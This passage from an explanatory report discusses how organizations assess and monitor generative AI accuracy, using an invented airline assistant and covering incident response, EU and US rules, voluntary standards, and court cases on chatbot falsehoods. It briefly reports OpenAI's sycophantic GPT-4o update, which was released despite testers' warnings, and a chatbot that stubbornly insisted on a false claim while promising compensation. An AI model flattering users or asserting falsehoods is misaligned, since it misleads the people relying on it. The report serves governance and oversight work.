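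Any such result needs a date because voting rules change with every election, as States United's *AI and Elections* points out. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuing checks so that the public can understand how AI systems affect politics. A company monitoring its own system can do the equivalent by recording the model version, instructions, settings and date with every graded answer.

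### Incidents and withdrawal

One participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what the plan is when monitoring finds a problem. The airline needs to write that plan before release, since the worst problems will probably happen on a stormy night with few managers on duty. The plan should name someone on each shift who can restrict the assistant or switch it off without asking permission.

Suppose a grader finds that the assistant told a passenger they didn't need a visa for a country that introduced a visa requirement last week. The person on duty immediately stops the assistant from answering any visa questions. Staff then save the conversation, the passages the search found and the model version, because a later repair may make the error impossible to reproduce. They search the logs for everyone else who asked about that country and contact those who haven't flown yet. Whether the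 airline owes anything to passengers who have already flown is a legal question.

The airline can find affected passengers only if it has kept its logs and can connect them to bookings. Keeping logs conflicts with deleting conversations quickly, but the airline could keep visa conversations until the trip is over and delete most others within days.

Switching off the whole assistant would send up to 10,000 questions a day to the phone lines, and many callers would get no answer. Switching it off is still the right choice when the fault is severe and staff can't tell which subjects it affects. The airline should also keep its last good model and instructions ready so that it can go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after its sycophantic GPT-4o update. It should not restore old documents at the same time, or the assistant will go back to giving the cabin limit as 10 kilograms.

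### When to assess the system again

Most changes need only a partial retest. Rao and colleagues list the question of what should trigger a new evaluation among those the field has not settled, so the airline has to draw up its own rules, perhaps like these:

| Event | What the airline repeats |
|---|---|
| An edited page | The test questions on that subject |
| New instructions or search software | The full test of 3,000 questions and the visa test |
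| A new model from the supplier | Both tests, a fresh check of the judge's accuracy, and a staged release |
| A new use, such as changing bookings | The whole assessment, beginning with the list of uses and harms |
| A new group of users, such as travel agents or speakers of another language | The whole assessment |
| A severe failure, or an outcome nobody had listed | The whole assessment |

Language is on the list because a system can perform worse in one language than in another. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A company that treated adding Spanish as only a translation job would have missed this difference.

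The table allows a team to make 50 small edits in a year and retest each one separately without ever checking how they work together. Microsoft's rule of updating every assessment at least once a year would close this loophole.

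## What laws and courts require, and whether assessments change decisions

So far the invented airline has set its own pass mark, chosen its own graders and written its own rules for retesting. Some organizations have less freedom because a law or government order requires them to test their AI systems. None of the rules and standards described here sets a maximum rate of false content, so these organizations still have to choose their own limit.

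### The European Union's rule on accuracy

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must state that level and how the provider measured it. Under Recital 74, an explanatory note to the Act, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. In practice, the provider chooses the figure, and the authorities can dispute it later.

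A declared score is useful to a buyer only if the buyer knows what was counted. The invented airline's assistant, for example, scores 96% when testers count answers and 99.2% when they count claims. The Act leaves this problem to future benchmarks and measurement methods, which the European Commission must encourage.

Two other articles, neither of which specifies a numerical standard, resemble parts of the airline's own assessment. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system against predefined metrics and thresholds before release, and Article 72 requires them to collect data on its performance after release.

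High-risk systems don't have to meet these requirements yet. The requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026 to systems in listed fields such as hiring, education and credit, and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It cites late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up the bodies that would check compliance.

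A system already in use before the new date is exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and remain exempt indefinitely. Few applications built on language models stay the same for long, though, and companies will probably argue about whether a supplier's model update is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

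The airline's assistant would almost certainly not be high-risk. Answering questions about baggage is not one of the listed fields, and the Omnibus clarifies that a system which only assists users or makes a service more efficient has no safety function. If the airline operated in Europe, it would still have to tell passengers that they are dealing with an AI system and take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Before the Omnibus, it had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output as artificial, whether or not it is accurate, in a form that software can read. Those with older systems had until December 2, 2026 to comply.

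### What US agencies have to do

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21, which binds federal agencies but not private companies. Its strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things such as housing, credit and jobs. Agencies had a year to document that each high-impact use met minimum practices. They must stop any use that doesn't, although intelligence agencies are exempt.

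The memo requires an agency to test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the agency can't inspect the inside of a model it rents, it must test from outside, for example by sending questions and observing the answers. It must also complete an impact assessment covering the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and a schedule for reassessment. Once the system is running, the agency's monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, which is the memo's closest equivalent to a search for unanticipated outcomes.

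An independent reviewer, who works for the same agency but took no part in developing the system, reads the impact assessment. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who must sign to accept the risk, so that official can't later claim not to have known about a problem the reviewer raised. But the reviewer has no veto, and OMB encourages agencies to give the decision to whoever is accountable for the results of using the system. That person will often want to go ahead, and OMB's memo doesn't prevent them from signing for a system that is wrong a tenth of the time.

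Agencies can be excused from the minimum practices in two ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them, but the memo doesn't define either limit. Pilots can be large, as with GovGPT, the New Zealand government's chatbot, which was open to the whole country.

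### Voluntary frameworks

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), on which the generative AI guide described earlier is based, is voluntary for everyone. It lists "valid and reliable" among the characteristics of a trustworthy system but sets no error limit. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing the references to misinformation need not affect tests for hallucination, since an airline can count wrong baggage limits in a model's answers without calling them misinformation. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft of version 2.0 for public comment, which replaced "artificial intelligence" in the title with "super intelligence".

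Two international standards are also voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organization manages its AI, and outside auditors can certify that an organization meets them. ISO/IEC 42005, the 2025 standard mentioned earlier, gives guidance on carrying out impact assessments. Neither sets a limit on false content. An airline with a 42001 certificate has shown an auditor that it has a process for managing errors, but its assistant could still be wrong 4% of the time. A customer can make certification compulsory for a supplier by including it as a condition of their contract.

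Banks in the United States face closer supervision. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including in customer service. The framework covers testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge. Examiners work for the regulator, so the bank doesn't choose who checks its systems.

The table shows how the European and US rules would treat four systems in December 2026. All four are invented.

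| System | What the AI rules require on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The airline's help assistant | Nothing specific |
| A European company's tool for ranking job applicants, already in use | Nothing now, and nothing after December 2, 2027 unless its design changes significantly |
| A model whose output largely decides who gets a US federal benefit | Testing, an impact assessment and monitoring now |
| A US agency's chatbot that only answers general questions | Probably none of the minimum practices, because its answers do not decide anything |

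The last row is awkward, because a false answer about a deadline can lead someone to miss out on a benefit, just as a wrong decision can. The agency makes no decision in that case because the person never applies.

### False answers in court

The airline still has to obey the ordinary law on misleading customers, whatever category its software falls into. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ruled on a case very similar to the airline's refund problem. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date of the ticket, but it linked to a page with the actual rule, which excluded applications after travel. Moffatt flew at the higher fare and applied for the reduction, and Air Canada refused.

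Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The link to the correct page didn't excuse Air Canada, because the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal handles small claims, and its rulings don't bind other courts. Its reasoning didn't depend on how the chatbot worked, so it would apply equally to a language model.

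A Chinese court took a more favorable view of a provider's precautions. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai's October 2026 article for the privacy association IAPP, describes a chatbot that gave a student false information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The student sued for compensation, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system is not a legal person, so the chatbot's promise didn't bind the provider. It also held that the provider would be liable only if it was at fault, and found no fault because the provider had warned users about the chatbot's limitations and had safeguards against hallucination. The court also found that the student had shown no actual harm.

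Precautions also mattered in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a court in the US state of Georgia decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary included a false claim that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation and lost. The court cited ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong and OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. The journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters could show no loss.

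The Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction in September 2025 against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, over a false statement that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact. German law doesn't require fault for this kind of injunction, so a developer can't avoid one by showing that it was careful. The order bars xAI from repeating the statement but doesn't award damages.

Cai concludes that courts increasingly hold providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucination. The Hangzhou and Georgia rulings fit that conclusion only weakly, since the providers had managed the risk well enough to win. The Air Canada ruling is the most relevant to the invented airline. People expect a general chatbot to make mistakes about a campus or a lawsuit, but an airline is the authority on its own fares, so a warning that its assistant may be wrong is less likely to excuse the airline.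 Moffatt had also lost money, unlike the student and Walters. Four cases from four legal systems are too few to tell which of these differences matters more.

A responsible AI assessment could help the airline in court by showing that it had taken care. It could also hurt the airline by showing that it released the assistant knowing that up to 100 answers a day might contain a material false claim. Leaving a known fault unrepaired would look even worse. If the assessment file contained a month-old note that the baggage page was out of date, the airline would struggle to call the answer of 10 kilograms an accident.

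Individual lawsuits put little pressure on a company whose errors each cost customers a small amount. At the invented airline's pass mark, false answers about refunds could cost passengers up to $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year. But if only one passenger in 100 made a claim, the airline would pay about $7,300 a year, far less than the salary of the employee who grades its answers every week. A regulator, a group lawsuit or bad publicity could make these errors more expensive for the airline.

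### What the Singapore pilot left out

If courts and laws leave so much to an organization's own assessment, it matters whether assessments change what organizations do. The Global AI Assurance Pilot seems a good place to look for evidence. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation brought together 17 organizations and 16 testing firms for the pilot, and no firm could test an application it had built or deployed.

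Many of the pilot's projects took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. The teams spent so long deciding what to test and how that they had limited time for testing, and most used only a few hundred test cases. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Confidentiality, security and privacy rules also made it hard for some testers to get access to data, the application's instructions or even the application itself.

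The organizers deliberately did not ask for the test results, and they excluded compliance with internal processes from the exercise. The report therefore contains no error rates. It also has no count of the organizations that repaired, delayed or withdrew an application because of what the testers found. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them in trial versions or with a limited group of users, so testing came too late to affect the initial decision to release those 16.

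The pilot also can't show whether two testers would reach the same verdict, though such agreement is one of the participants' goals for future standards. Two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot, but they looked for different problems. PRISM Eval tried to provoke unsafe content, and Guardrails AI simulated many kinds of traveler to find hallucinations and needless refusals.

Outside testers can be wrong too. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 92,000 prompts, but a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes in a guest article in the report that it takes about 10,000. That many prompts have only a 63% chance of revealing the failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). A client that hired a tester because it lacked this expertise might not notice the mistake. Participants in the pilot called for an accreditation scheme for testers. Accredited firms would profit from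 one, but errors like this are a good reason to have it.

### When organizations decide whether a rule applies

Since July 2023, New York City law has required employers that use automated tools to help choose job applicants to have an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants.

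These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether their tools fall under it. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might be ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for detecting discrimination. A ratio above 0.8 means that the tool selected each group more than 80% as often as the group it selected most often. Employers with worse results may have decided that they didn't need to publish.

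Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The New York law is about bias, but the same problem can arise with any assessment that an organization must do only if it classifies its own system as risky. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the US government's personnel agency told other agencies in August that some hiring uses, including AI that helps evaluate applicants, probably don't count as high-impact. That may be a fair reading where a person makes the decision and the AI's output is a minor factor, but busy people may come to rely on the output without anyone changing the classification.

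OMB's memo makes it easier than New York's law does for outsiders to dispute a decision that the rules don't apply. The memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including screening job applicants when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. An official who decides that a listed use isn't high-impact must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. An employer in New York that decides the law doesn't apply doesn't have to publish its reasons.

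Canada also relies on publishing assessments. Its federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire that produces an impact level from I to IV, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Departments publish the results, so anyone can see how a department rated its own system. However, readers can't tell from the published form whether the assessment changed anything, because it doesn't show what the department would have done without it.

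### Keeping assessments from becoming paperwork

Critics argue that self-assessment becomes paperwork that a team completes after it has decided to launch. The GovGPT form, with its empty sign-off table, is consistent with this. But staff know the system better than outsiders do, and a team that has to write down possible harms early may redesign the product before anyone tests it. Such changes are hard to count, so if a company completes 200 assessments and never stops a release, it could mean that its teams fixed every serious fault in time or that its reviewers approve everything.

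The usual remedies are outside testers, publication and the power to stop a release, and each works only under certain conditions. An outside tester is less involved in the project than the team, but a firm that the team chooses and pays has a reason to keep the team happy. The organization could instead let its risk department or its customers choose the firm. Bank examiners are more independent still, because their employer has no stake in the product.

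Publication works when somebody has a reason to read the material. Job applicants have little use for a bias audit on a company's website if they can't find or understand it, but a rival, a journalist or a lawyer with an injured client may read it closely. OMB's memo requires agencies to publish summaries of their waivers and classifications but not the impact assessments themselves, which would be more useful to these readers.

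The power to stop a release probably matters most, because without it a tester's findings are only advice. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though expert testers had told the company that something felt off. The Digital Omnibus gives the European Union's AI Office powers over the systems it supervises directly. The office can inspect premises, order companies to give it access to their systems and to keep their records, and appoint independent experts. It can also order a company to correct a breach, and fine the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses.

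Even a regulator with these powers would find it hard to prove that a system's accuracy was not "appropriate". A compliance officer at the airline has an easier job, needing only to show that 4% is more than 1%. A veto is therefore much easier to use if the organization sets a pass mark before testing. A regulator could ask to see the pass mark, the date it was set and the test result.

Organizations could also collect the evidence that the Singapore pilot lacks, with little effort. Before seeing the test results, the person responsible for the release would write down what they intended to do, and afterwards what they did and why. After a few dozen assessments, the organization could count how often a result had changed the plan. The invented airline's first entry would show that the airline intended to release its assistant, found that 4% of answers were false, repaired its documents and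 search, and released the assistant only after it had passed a second test.
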